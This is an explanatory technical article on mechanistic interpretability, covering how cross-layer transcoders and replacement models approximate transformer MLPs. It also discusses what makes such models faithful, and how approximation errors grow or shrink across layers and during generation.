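# When approximate replacement models can faithfully explain a sensitive network

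## What is a replacement model, and what would make it faithful?

A replacement model is a copy of a neural network in which researchers have swapped some components for approximations that people can read. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, uses these copies because the original components are close to unreadable. Researchers study the copy and then make claims about the original. But every swapped component gets its output slightly wrong, and the rest of the network computes with those errors. How much of what holds for the copy also holds for the original depends on how those errors affect the rest of the computation.

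### The transformer and its neurons

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream.

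A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, the attention pattern, and brings in a weighted mix of what the stream holds there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $x_\ell$ for the input to that layer's MLP,

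$$x_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = x_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell).$$

So the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additive form as the property that lets an analyst split a computation into contributions from separate components. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score per possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The equations leave out normalization, which divides the vector entering each component by a number that depends on the vector itself. This division, the attention patterns and the MLP's activation function are the nonlinear parts of the computation.

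Most neurons in an MLP, the numbers in its middle layer, are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. This makes them hard to interpret individually, though they would otherwise be the natural units to read. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions and so has to spread each concept over many neurons. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need.

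### From sparse autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

If concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, an analyst can try to learn those directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad L = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

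Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is that feature's direction. The first term of the loss $L$ penalizes inaccuracy, the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Requiring sparsity adds some error, but a dictionary that used every feature on every token would be impossible to read.

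An SAE describes what a vector contains, but not how the network computed it. A typical SAE feature is a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing one feature through an MLP to the next means accounting for all of them, and the result holds only for the input at hand. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by approximating the MLP itself. Their transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes in the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, with a loss of $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1$. The direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is then the product of the earlier feature's activation on this input and a dot product of two learned vectors, which is the same for all inputs. From these fixed weights, they could tell that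 one feature in GPT-2 small responded to fragments of Polish surnames without looking at any text that activated it.

The change from SAEs to transcoders made faithfulness more important, because a model of the computation can fit the data well and still get the computation wrong. Olah (2025) remarks in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a clumsy dictionary of representations may be hard to work with but does not mislead anyone about what the activations contain. Published comparisons also disagree about how accurate transcoders are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) records one in which they match or beat SAEs and another in which they are strictly worse.

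With one transcoder per layer, the same feature tends to turn up again and again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path seven steps long that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Their remedy was the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The encoder computes the feature activations $a_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, and the decoder adds up everything that features at this layer and before it write there:

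$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x_\ell\right), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a_k.$$

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. With $y_\ell$ for the true MLP output, training minimizes

$$L = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat y_\ell - y_\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_{\ell,i}\right).$$

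Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting active features. Multiplying by the decoder's norm prevents the CLT from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its decoders to compensate.

In the Copenhagen example, the CLT collapsed the whole chain into features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues present this as both a gain in readability and a risk, since the original network may really contain the chain. A CLT also needs many parameters. A feature at the first layer needs a separate decoder vector for every layer above it, so the parameter count grows with the square of the network's depth. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial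 model of the time.

### Building the full and the local replacement model

Given a trained CLT, the full replacement model follows almost at once. To run it on a prompt:

1. Embed the tokens and apply attention exactly as the original would, computing the attention pattern afresh.
2. Where the original would run its MLP, compute the CLT features from the current residual stream instead.
3. Add up what the features at this and all earlier layers write to this layer, and put the sum $\hat y_\ell$ into the stream in place of the MLP's output.
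4. Go on to the next layer with the altered stream, and at the end read off the probabilities of the next token.

Problems start at the fourth step because the CLT was trained only on activations from the original network. In the full replacement model, it receives activations that its own earlier errors have already shifted. Ameisen and colleagues note that these errors can compound across layers. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original's top next-token prediction on only about half of their test prompts.

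They therefore did most of their analysis on a second object, the local replacement model, which they build anew for each prompt:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators and the true output of every MLP.
2. Swap the MLPs for the CLT, but use the recorded attention patterns and denominators as fixed constants.
3. At every layer and token position, add back the difference $y_\ell - \hat y_\ell$ between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction, again as a constant.

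The local model now matches the original exactly on that prompt, in every activation and in the output. It is built to match, so the match is not evidence of its quality. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. If the prompt or a number inside the network changes, the recorded constants are no longer correct.

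What the local model buys is linearity. With attention and normalization frozen, the only nonlinearities left are the features' own thresholds, and the analyst can draw the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the embedded tokens of the prompt, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the error nodes, which carry the added-back reconstruction error. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

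$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the rate at which the target's input changes with it, summed over all direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention. A target feature's total input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones. They affect everything downstream, and the graph offers no account of where they came from. Since a raw graph can have millions of edges, the last step is to prune it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

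Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer Austin. They state that such a graph is a hypothesis about the original network, to be tested by changing features there and observing the effects. They estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

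Freezing attention also leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier token "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part. Researchers have since begun to address this by approximating attention with sparse units too. The group OpenMOSS calls the results complete replacement models, and by 2026 the interpretability platform Neuronpedia could draw graphs for them. The MLP-only construction remains in use, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) still describes circuit tracing in terms of it.

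### Jacobians, and what it means to stretch an error

The edge weights above are derivatives, and so is the quantity that governs the growth of errors. The Jacobian of a map is the matrix of derivatives that says how a small change in each input number changes each output number. Take a map on two numbers, $f(u,v) = (u^2,\; v/2)$. Its Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2u & 0\\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

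At $u=1.5$, $v=1$ the diagonal entries are 3 and 0.5. Raising $u$ by 0.01 moves the first output from 2.25 to 2.2801, about three times the change, while raising $v$ by 0.01 moves the second output by only 0.005. The map is expansive at this point, in the loose sense that it stretches small differences in at least some directions (the word also has a stricter meaning in dynamical systems theory). At $u=0.2$ the entries are 0.4 and 0.5, and the map shrinks every small difference. Whether an error grows or shrinks therefore depends on the network's current state and the error's direction.

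The Jacobian of several consecutive layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians. In a transformer, each layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a correction, because the residual stream carries its contents forward. An error in the stream persists by default, and what the layer adds can enlarge it or cancel part of it.

### Four ways to measure the mismatch

For a single component, the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), a normalized form of the reconstruction error:

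$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar y\|^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average output. Zero means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than always guessing the average. Some papers report explained variance, which is $1-\mathrm{FVU}$. In the example in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), an explained variance of 0.8046 means that the approximation preserves 80.46% of the variance, so the FVU is just under 0.2. Nothing in this number reflects whether the missing fifth mattered to the network.

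The other measures look at the network's output after the swap. Suppose that on the Dallas prompt the original gives Austin a probability of 0.6 and Houston 0.3, while the replacement gives them 0.5 and 0.4, and the two agree on all other tokens. Top-1 agreement asks only whether both networks rank the same token first. They do here, so this prompt counts as a full success. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions,

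$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_{\text{orig}}(i)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(i)}{p_{\text{repl}}(i)},$$

and comes to about 0.023 with natural logarithms. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. Papers differ in the details; *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for one, computes it over the top 100 logits only.

The increase in cross-entropy loss depends on which token actually came next in the text. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Dunefsky and colleagues measured the average loss over a large dataset, first with the original network and then with one MLP replaced by its transcoder, and took the difference. In the example, the replacement's loss is 0.18 higher than the original's if the next token is "Austin" and 0.29 lower if it is "Houston", although the replacement's predictions differ from the original's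 by the same amount in both cases. Such gains and losses cancel in an average, so a small increase in loss can hide considerable disagreement on single prompts. Some papers divide the increase by the increase from deleting the component altogether and report the share of the loss recovered, so their figure also depends on how much damage the deletion does.

### Three senses of "faithful"

These measures concern values on given inputs. Researchers usually want to claim more than that, and the word "faithful" covers at least three claims. *Output faithfulness* means that the replacement's outputs agree with the original's on the same input. *Mechanistic faithfulness* means that the two respond in the same way to the same internal changes, and Ameisen and colleagues define the term by such perturbations. *Statistical validity* means that the two agree on averages over many inputs or long runs,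 even if they differ in individual cases.

They differ in a network small enough to check by hand. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents the network, and a LessWrong post on the same work gives the details. The network takes four inputs $a, b, c, d$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand so that it does this in two steps. The first layer has four neurons, $e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$ and three like it (ReLU turns negative numbers into zero), and exactly one of them equals 1 for each XOR that is true. The second layer computes $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which equals 1 only if both XORs are true.

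They then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough features and enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly, so output faithfulness is complete, but it used no features at the second layer. Eight features at the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them recognized the input combinations for which the answer is true and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. For example, the answer is true when $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$, $d=-1$. If $e$ is set to zero between the layers on this input, $i$ drops from 1 to 0 in the original but stays at 1 in the replacement, because nothing in the replacement computes the answer from $e$. An attribution graph of the replacement would show a one-step calculation, while the original network uses two steps.

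Statistical validity can hold where output faithfulness fails. Another replacement, which computes (a XOR b) AND NOT (c XOR d), outputs "true" on four of the 16 inputs, exactly as often as the original, so it is reliable for estimating that frequency. But its output differs from the original's on eight inputs, including all four where the original outputs "true".

The CLT takes its shortcut because the training loss favours skipping steps. Once a feature is active, letting it write to one more layer adds little to the sparsity penalty, while a new feature at a later layer adds a full penalty of its own. People disagreed under the post about whether this matters. One commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers answered that two networks could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other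 by the method taught in school, and a graph of the first would still be a false description of the second. Both have a point, and defining faithfulness by internal changes helps because it lets us test the disagreement with an experiment.

Per-layer transcoders have less freedom to reach the right output by a different computation, since each must match the true output after a single step. Olah shows that they can still do so. His original network computes the absolute value of each input number separately. In the transcoder's training data, he repeated one point whose first three coordinates are 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder learned a feature that recognizes this point and outputs the memorized answer, while the original has no such feature. At that point the original's Jacobian is diagonal, so a small change to the first input changes only the first output. In the transcoder, the same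 change affects all of the first three outputs. Olah describes the note as preliminary and low-confidence, but the example shows, without a large model, that two maps can nearly agree in value at a point and still respond differently to small changes in the input there.

A replacement model works next to such points all the time, because each layer receives a stream that earlier errors have already displaced. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the gap between the replacement's residual stream and the original's after layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ the Jacobian of the original layer, and $\varepsilon_\ell$ the new error that the approximation makes there. While the gap is small,

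$$\delta_\ell \approx J_\ell\,\delta_{\ell-1} + \varepsilon_\ell.$$

Suppose each of 18 layers contributes a new error of length 0.01, all pointing the same way. If the layers neither stretch nor shrink errors in this direction, the final gap is 0.18. If each layer shrinks them to 0.7 of their length, the gap levels off near 0.03. If each stretches them by a factor of 1.3, the gap reaches about 3.7, more than 300 times the error at any single layer. The reconstruction term in the CLT's loss penalizes the size of each $\varepsilon_\ell$, measured on the original network's own activations. It contains no $J_\ell$, so two errors of the same length receive the same penalty even if later layers stretch one and erase the other.

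## How fast do small errors grow inside a language model?

The recursion for the gap between a replacement and its original comes from a single subtraction. Write $F_\ell$ for what layer $\ell$ of the original does to the residual stream at all token positions together, since attention carries errors from one position to another. The original applies it to $h_{\ell-1}$. The replacement starts from $h_{\ell-1}+\delta_{\ell-1}$ and makes its fresh error $\varepsilon_\ell$ on that displaced input, so

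$$\delta_\ell = F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}+\delta_{\ell-1}) - F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \varepsilon_\ell \;\approx\; J_\ell\,\delta_{\ell-1} + \varepsilon_\ell .$$

The first equality is exact. The second step treats the layer as linear over the width of the gap, which is safe only while the gap is small compared with the distance over which the Jacobian changes. Putting the recursion into itself layer by layer gives

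$$\delta_L \approx \sum_{k=1}^{L} J_L J_{L-1}\cdots J_{k+1}\,\varepsilon_k .$$

Every fresh error passes through all the later layers, and whatever is left of it at the end goes into the sum.

In the earlier example of 18 layers, all the fresh errors pointed the same way. The table adds the case of independent directions, with a fresh error of length 0.05 at each layer and the same growth factor throughout:

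| Growth factor per layer | Final gap if all errors are aligned | Typical final gap if their directions are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

The lengths of aligned errors add, while for independent errors the squared lengths add, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. An approximation that errs the same way everywhere, for instance with outputs that are always slightly too small, would produce a gap closer to the one in the aligned column. The growth factor also determines which layers contribute most to the final gap. With aligned errors and a factor of 1.2, the first five layers account for about 62% of it. With a factor of 0.9, the last five account for nearly half, and the early errors have mostly decayed.

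### Why multiplying the layers' worst cases overstates growth

A single growth factor is a convenience, since a Jacobian stretches some directions more than others. The most it can stretch any small difference is its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}(J)$. These values bound the growth through the whole network:

$$\sigma_{\max}(J_L\cdots J_1)\;\le\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\sigma_{\max}(J_\ell).$$

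The bound is correct but usually far too high. Error growth reaches it only if each layer sends the direction it stretches most into the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a largest singular value of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every error unchanged. For 18 of these alternating layers, the bound is 262,144 and the true growth is 1.

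Trained models are closer to this example than to the worst case. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. It compares the 64 directions into which each layer writes most strongly with the 64 to which the next layer is most sensitive. The overlap was at or near 0.016, which is what two unrelated sets of directions would have. An error that one layer has amplified as much as it can therefore tends to reach the next layer with no special alignment to the directions to which that layer is most sensitive.

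The finite-time Lyapunov exponent avoids the problem because it takes the product first and the singular value afterwards:

$$\Lambda = \frac1L \log \sigma_{\max}(J_L\cdots J_1).$$

Across the full stack of layers, a small error in the most sensitive direction grows by an average factor of $e^\Lambda$ per layer, so a growth factor of 1.2 corresponds to $\Lambda\approx0.18$.

### Order and chaos before language models

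Physicists put this question to random networks long before anyone could put it to a language model. As Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, recounts, Sompolinsky and colleagues described a chaotic phase in random recurrent networks in 1988, and Poole and colleagues found an order-to-chaos transition over the depth of random feedforward networks in 2016. In a wide network with activation function $\phi$ and weight variance $\sigma_w^2$, one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by

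$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{Q}\,G)^2\big],$$

where $G$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $Q$ is the variance at which the layers' inputs settle. Nearby inputs converge if $\chi<1$ and separate if $\chi>1$. The exponent per layer is $\tfrac12\log\chi$, the form that *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) still uses. For ReLU, whose derivative is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, the boundary lies at a weight variance of 2. Signals travel far only near the boundary, so very deep networks train well only if they start there. Residual connections soften the transition and turn exponential growth into something closer to a power of the depth.

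Training moves a network away from these starting conditions. In *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Akashi and colleagues (2024) computed finite-time exponents for several trained networks and compared them with untrained copies. Every layer of BERT-mini, a four-layer transformer, expanded small differences, and much more strongly after training. A five-layer MLP, by contrast, contracted differences overall, although its first three layers mostly expanded them.

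### Training makes single layers more expansive, but hardly the whole stack

Farid's measurements of November 2026 follow the exponents through the training of a language model. They use Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from the whole of training: eleven checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter model (6 layers) and six of the 160-million-parameter model (12 layers), from random initialization to the final step, 143,000. Farid treated each layer as a map on the full residual stream of a 16-token context and estimated its largest singular value $\sigma_\ell$ with ten rounds of power iteration, a method that repeatedly applies the Jacobian and its transpose to a vector until the vector turns towards the most stretched direction. The per-layer figure is a relative exponent,

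$$\tilde\Lambda_\ell = \log\sigma_\ell - \log\frac{\|h_\ell\|}{\|h_{\ell-1}\|},$$

that is, the stretching beyond the growth of the stream itself. A third quantity, the coherence $\kappa$, divides the logarithm of the whole stack's largest stretch by the sum of the layers' $\log\sigma_\ell$. It would equal 1 if each layer handed its most stretched direction to the next. All values are means over eight prompts.

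| | Pythia-70M, start → end | Pythia-160M, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent of a layer | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, $\Lambda$ | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Coherence $\kappa$ | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

At initialization the relative exponents fall with depth, from 1.20 to 0.53 in the smaller model and from 1.19 to 0.39 in the larger. By the end of training, every layer is more expansive, and the layer average is still rising at the last checkpoint. The exponent of the smaller model's last layer first drops from 0.53 to 0.22 at step 128, before all layers begin to expand. The whole-stack exponent of Pythia-70M, by contrast, stays between 1.11 and 1.18 from step 4,000 on, which is less than 3% of the way through training. Falling coherence explains both trends, because each layer stretches its most expanded direction more, but these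 directions are less aligned between consecutive layers.

These values are logarithms per layer, so even "nearly flat" differences compound with depth. Over 12 layers, the step from 0.45 to 0.58 raises the largest stretch across all of Pythia-160M from about 220-fold to about 1,050-fold. That is a real increase, but tiny beside what the layer-by-layer bound would suggest. With a coherence of 0.22, the product of the twelve separate worst cases is more than $10^{13}$.

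A thousandfold stretch is also a worst case, for an error that enters at the first layer in the most sensitive direction. There is no obvious reason for reconstruction errors to point in that direction, and those that enter at later layers pass through fewer layers. The measurements cover only two very small models, short contexts and eight prompts. Farid leaves open whether the pattern holds at scale.

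Fernando and Guitchounts offer a partial check on models about fifty times larger. They multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and computed the product's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share most of the stretching. It was 6.7 out of 4,096 dimensions, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. In OLMo, the effective rank was about 326 at random initialization and about 42 at the end of training, so the stretching becomes more concentrated as the model learns. Effective rank measures how concentrated the stretching is, but not how strong it is. Still, it implies that two new errors of equal size at an early layer can differ greatly in size by the last layer, depending on how much of each lies in a handful of directions.

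Both sets of results imply that the product of layer bounds is the wrong number to use, but they differ on where the mismatch between layers comes from. Farid finds that alignment between layers falls during training, while Fernando and Guitchounts attribute most of the mismatch to the architecture, because they also find it in the untrained OLMo. One measure follows the single most stretched direction and the other compares sets of 64 directions, and nobody has computed both on the same model.

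### Errors compared with a growing stream

Absolute length can mislead, because the stream usually gets longer with depth and the next component reads a normalized copy of it. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write out the derivative of RMSNorm, the usual form of normalization: it divides a small error by the root-mean-square size of the stream's entries and removes the part of the error that points along the stream itself. What the next layer responds to is therefore the error relative to the stream. If a layer stretches the gap by a factor $g_\ell$ while the stream grows by a factor $n_\ell$, then in the linear regime

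$$\frac{\|\delta_\ell\|}{\|h_\ell\|} \;\lesssim\; \frac{g_\ell}{n_\ell}\,\frac{\|\delta_{\ell-1}\|}{\|h_{\ell-1}\|} + \frac{\|\varepsilon_\ell\|}{\|h_\ell\|}.$$

The relative error follows the same recursion with a different growth factor. If an error grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer and the residual stream grows by a factor of 1.25, the error relative to the stream shrinks to 0.96 of its previous value at each layer.

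Whether a small change or the residual stream grows faster seems to depend on the model. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, changed one input embedding and followed the change through the layers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, the change grew at nearly the same rate as the stream. In Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, the stream grew much faster, so the change shrank as a fraction of it. This would be good news for replacements of large models, but the trend did not hold in the OLMo-2 family, and a changed input embedding differs from an error that an MLP approximation introduces in a middle layer.

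Jaca and colleagues also analyzed the layer's components separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and repeated this analysis on Phi-4-mini. The largest singular value was above 1 for both the MLP and attention at every layer, and for attention it grew roughly with the square root of the context length. Normalization counteracts that growth, and the residual connection carries forward the part of the error that normalization removes from the next component's input. When they followed a finite perturbation through all these components together, it grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. On the plateau, its size was proportional to the size of the initial perturbation (fitted exponent $0.993\pm0.007$). This directly supports the linear step in the recursion, at least for perturbations as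 small as theirs.

Other measurements draw the profile over depth differently:

- *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that residual streams moved to an artificial position tend to drift back towards their average path, most reliably after a displacement in the middle layers.
- *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tested the effect of hardware-style faults on benchmark accuracy. With faults in any of the first 29 blocks of a Phi model, accuracy on the ARC benchmark stayed between 81.26 and 82.21. With faults in the last three it fell to between 80.16 and 80.39.
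- *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) nudged a single coordinate in the sentence "Cats are animals" and saw the disturbance converge in shallow layers and diverge in deep ones.

Some of the disagreement comes from how error is measured. An error near the end has few layers left to dampen it, so it can affect the answer more, even in a region where errors shrink on average. The last of these findings also rests largely on one sentence and a few coordinates, so it is weaker evidence than the profile from Jaca and colleagues.

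### Flat regions with sharp edges

The linear recursion assumes that the Jacobian at the original's state still applies at the replacement's. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that this assumption often fails over larger distances. They took the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "very" replaced by "in", and recorded the residual stream at the last position after the first layer. They then replaced the first prompt's vector $A$ with the mixture $A+\alpha(B-A)$, where $B$ is the second prompt's vector, increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in 50 steps, and measured how far the final activations moved.

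Along a path between the vectors of two dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then barely changed again. For prompts with similar meanings ("a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust"), the output changed nearly evenly along the whole path, which the researchers take to mean that both vectors lie in one region. Over 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, in OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jump became steeper with model size and with training. In randomly initialized models, the output changed almost linearly. The regions are also large, as a path between dissimilar prompts seemed to cross only one edge while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last MLP changed sign.

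The toy curve $1/(1+e^{-50(\alpha-0.5)})$ shows how such an edge amplifies an error. At $\alpha=0.1$, an error of 0.05 changes the output by less than one part in ten million. At $\alpha=0.48$, the same error moves the output from 0.27 to 0.82. A Jacobian computed on the flat part predicts almost no effect at any distance, so a replacement model can look safe by every local measure until an error carries it over an edge.

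Janiak and colleagues call their results initial. Most of them concern the residual stream after the first layer. After the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. They saw similar behaviour in several other model families but not in Gemma. Straight lines between two real activations are also a special choice of direction. Reconstruction errors may point in other directions, and they can do more damage than random errors of the same size.

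### When the model feeds its output back

Errors can also spread from one pass through the layers to the next, because during generation the model appends each chosen token to its context and runs again. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, an error changes the choice only if it shifts the top two logits relative to each other by more than the gap between them. Below that threshold, the runs with and without the error append the same token, and the difference survives only in the stored activations of earlier positions, which later tokens attend to.

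Jaca and colleagues observed this in chains of thought, the step-by-step text that reasoning models write before an answer. They shifted the prompt's embeddings by between $2.5\times10^{-4}$ and $5\times10^{-4}$ and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continue with greedy decoding. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced identical text while their hidden states stayed close or even drew closer. Then one token differed, and the runs separated within a few steps. To test whether attention carries the hidden difference, they limited how many tokens back the model could attend. The runs never diverged with a window of one token, but diverged almost immediately with slightly larger windows. At intermediate sizes, the shifted prompt left the window before any token changed, and the runs never diverged.

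The researchers interpret these results as signs of chaos, along with recurrence patterns and fractal dimensions in the last layer that resemble those of known chaotic systems. The evidence for sensitivity is strong, but the evidence for chaos in the strict sense is weaker, because strict chaos requires a steady exponential growth rate, and a curve that is flat and then jumps doesn't yield one. The researchers say they could not get a robust exponent for this reason, so they used the time to the first different token instead. The divergence experiments also rely mainly on one small model.

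Small errors are less likely to change a generated text as it repeats itself in a loop. Farid found that greedy decoding in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M ended in a repeating loop for 37 of 40 prompts, and that the smallest logit gap in a loop widened with each repetition. In GPT-2, the median rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth. At those medians, an error just large enough to change the text in the second cycle would be about a tenth of the size needed in the twentieth.

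Jones removed the threshold. Instead of choosing a token, the model averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back as its next input. The prompt stays fixed and the context doesn't grow, so the loop is an ordinary smooth map $F$ from one vector to the next, and its exponents exist in the usual sense. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, the derivative splits into two parts,

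$$DF = \frac1T\,\Sigma_p\,J,$$

where $T$ is the sampling temperature, $J$ the Jacobian of the whole network and $\Sigma_p$ the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's own next-token distribution. $\Sigma_p$ is large when several quite different tokens compete and almost vanishes when one dominates. Near-ties are thus the sensitive places here as well, without any jump.

Across fifteen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, changing the temperature, together with adding a constant vector to the residual stream, moved the loop between repeating cycles and chaos. Jones counted a loop as chaotic if its largest exponent over a finite run exceeded 0.001 and no cycle appeared. Temperature alone was enough in eleven of fourteen dense models. Multiplying single-step bounds greatly overestimated how fast errors grow. In the chaotic loops of one map, the product of these bounds implied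 an exponent of 2.98 per step, or about 20-fold growth, while the measured exponent was 0.30, or 1.35-fold. The bound was still 2.57 in loops that settle into cycles, where small differences die out. Taking the largest singular value over blocks of steps gave a tighter bound. In a sample of chaotic loops, the excess over the measured exponent fell from 2.72 with single steps to 0.32 with blocks of eight and 0.036 with a block of 32. Multiplying the Jacobians of several layers before taking a norm should likewise give a tighter error bound for a replacement model.

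Jones stresses that ordinary generation, with sampled tokens and a growing context, is a different system from the loops. Evidence connecting the two is weak so far. On two-digit multiplication, ordinary answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate for prompts whose loops are chaotic, but the difference vanished after Jones controlled for problem difficulty. Chaos alone would not make a replacement model useless, because under the conditions of shadowing theory an inexact run of a chaotic system stays close to some exact run.

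### How far a model differs from itself

An original network doesn't quite reproduce its own outputs either. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. In BF16, a common number format that keeps eight significant binary digits, $(256+1)+1$ gives 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it down, while $256+(1+1)$ gives 258. The order of summation on a graphics processor depends partly on the size of the batch, the set of requests it handles together, and differs between processors. The same weights and prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) tracks these errors layer by layer, much like the recursion above, with rounding as the source of new error.

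Small errors normally grow little within a single pass. *TTrace* (2025) tracked rounding errors through up to 128 transformer layers and found that the relative error stayed within a small constant times the precision of the number format. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with this, reporting that Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B either erase microscopic changes to the input or amplify them by factors of a million or more. It distinguishes three regimes: the smallest changes vanish in rounding, somewhat larger ones set off a cascade of rounding differences, and with still larger ones the model responds to the change itself.

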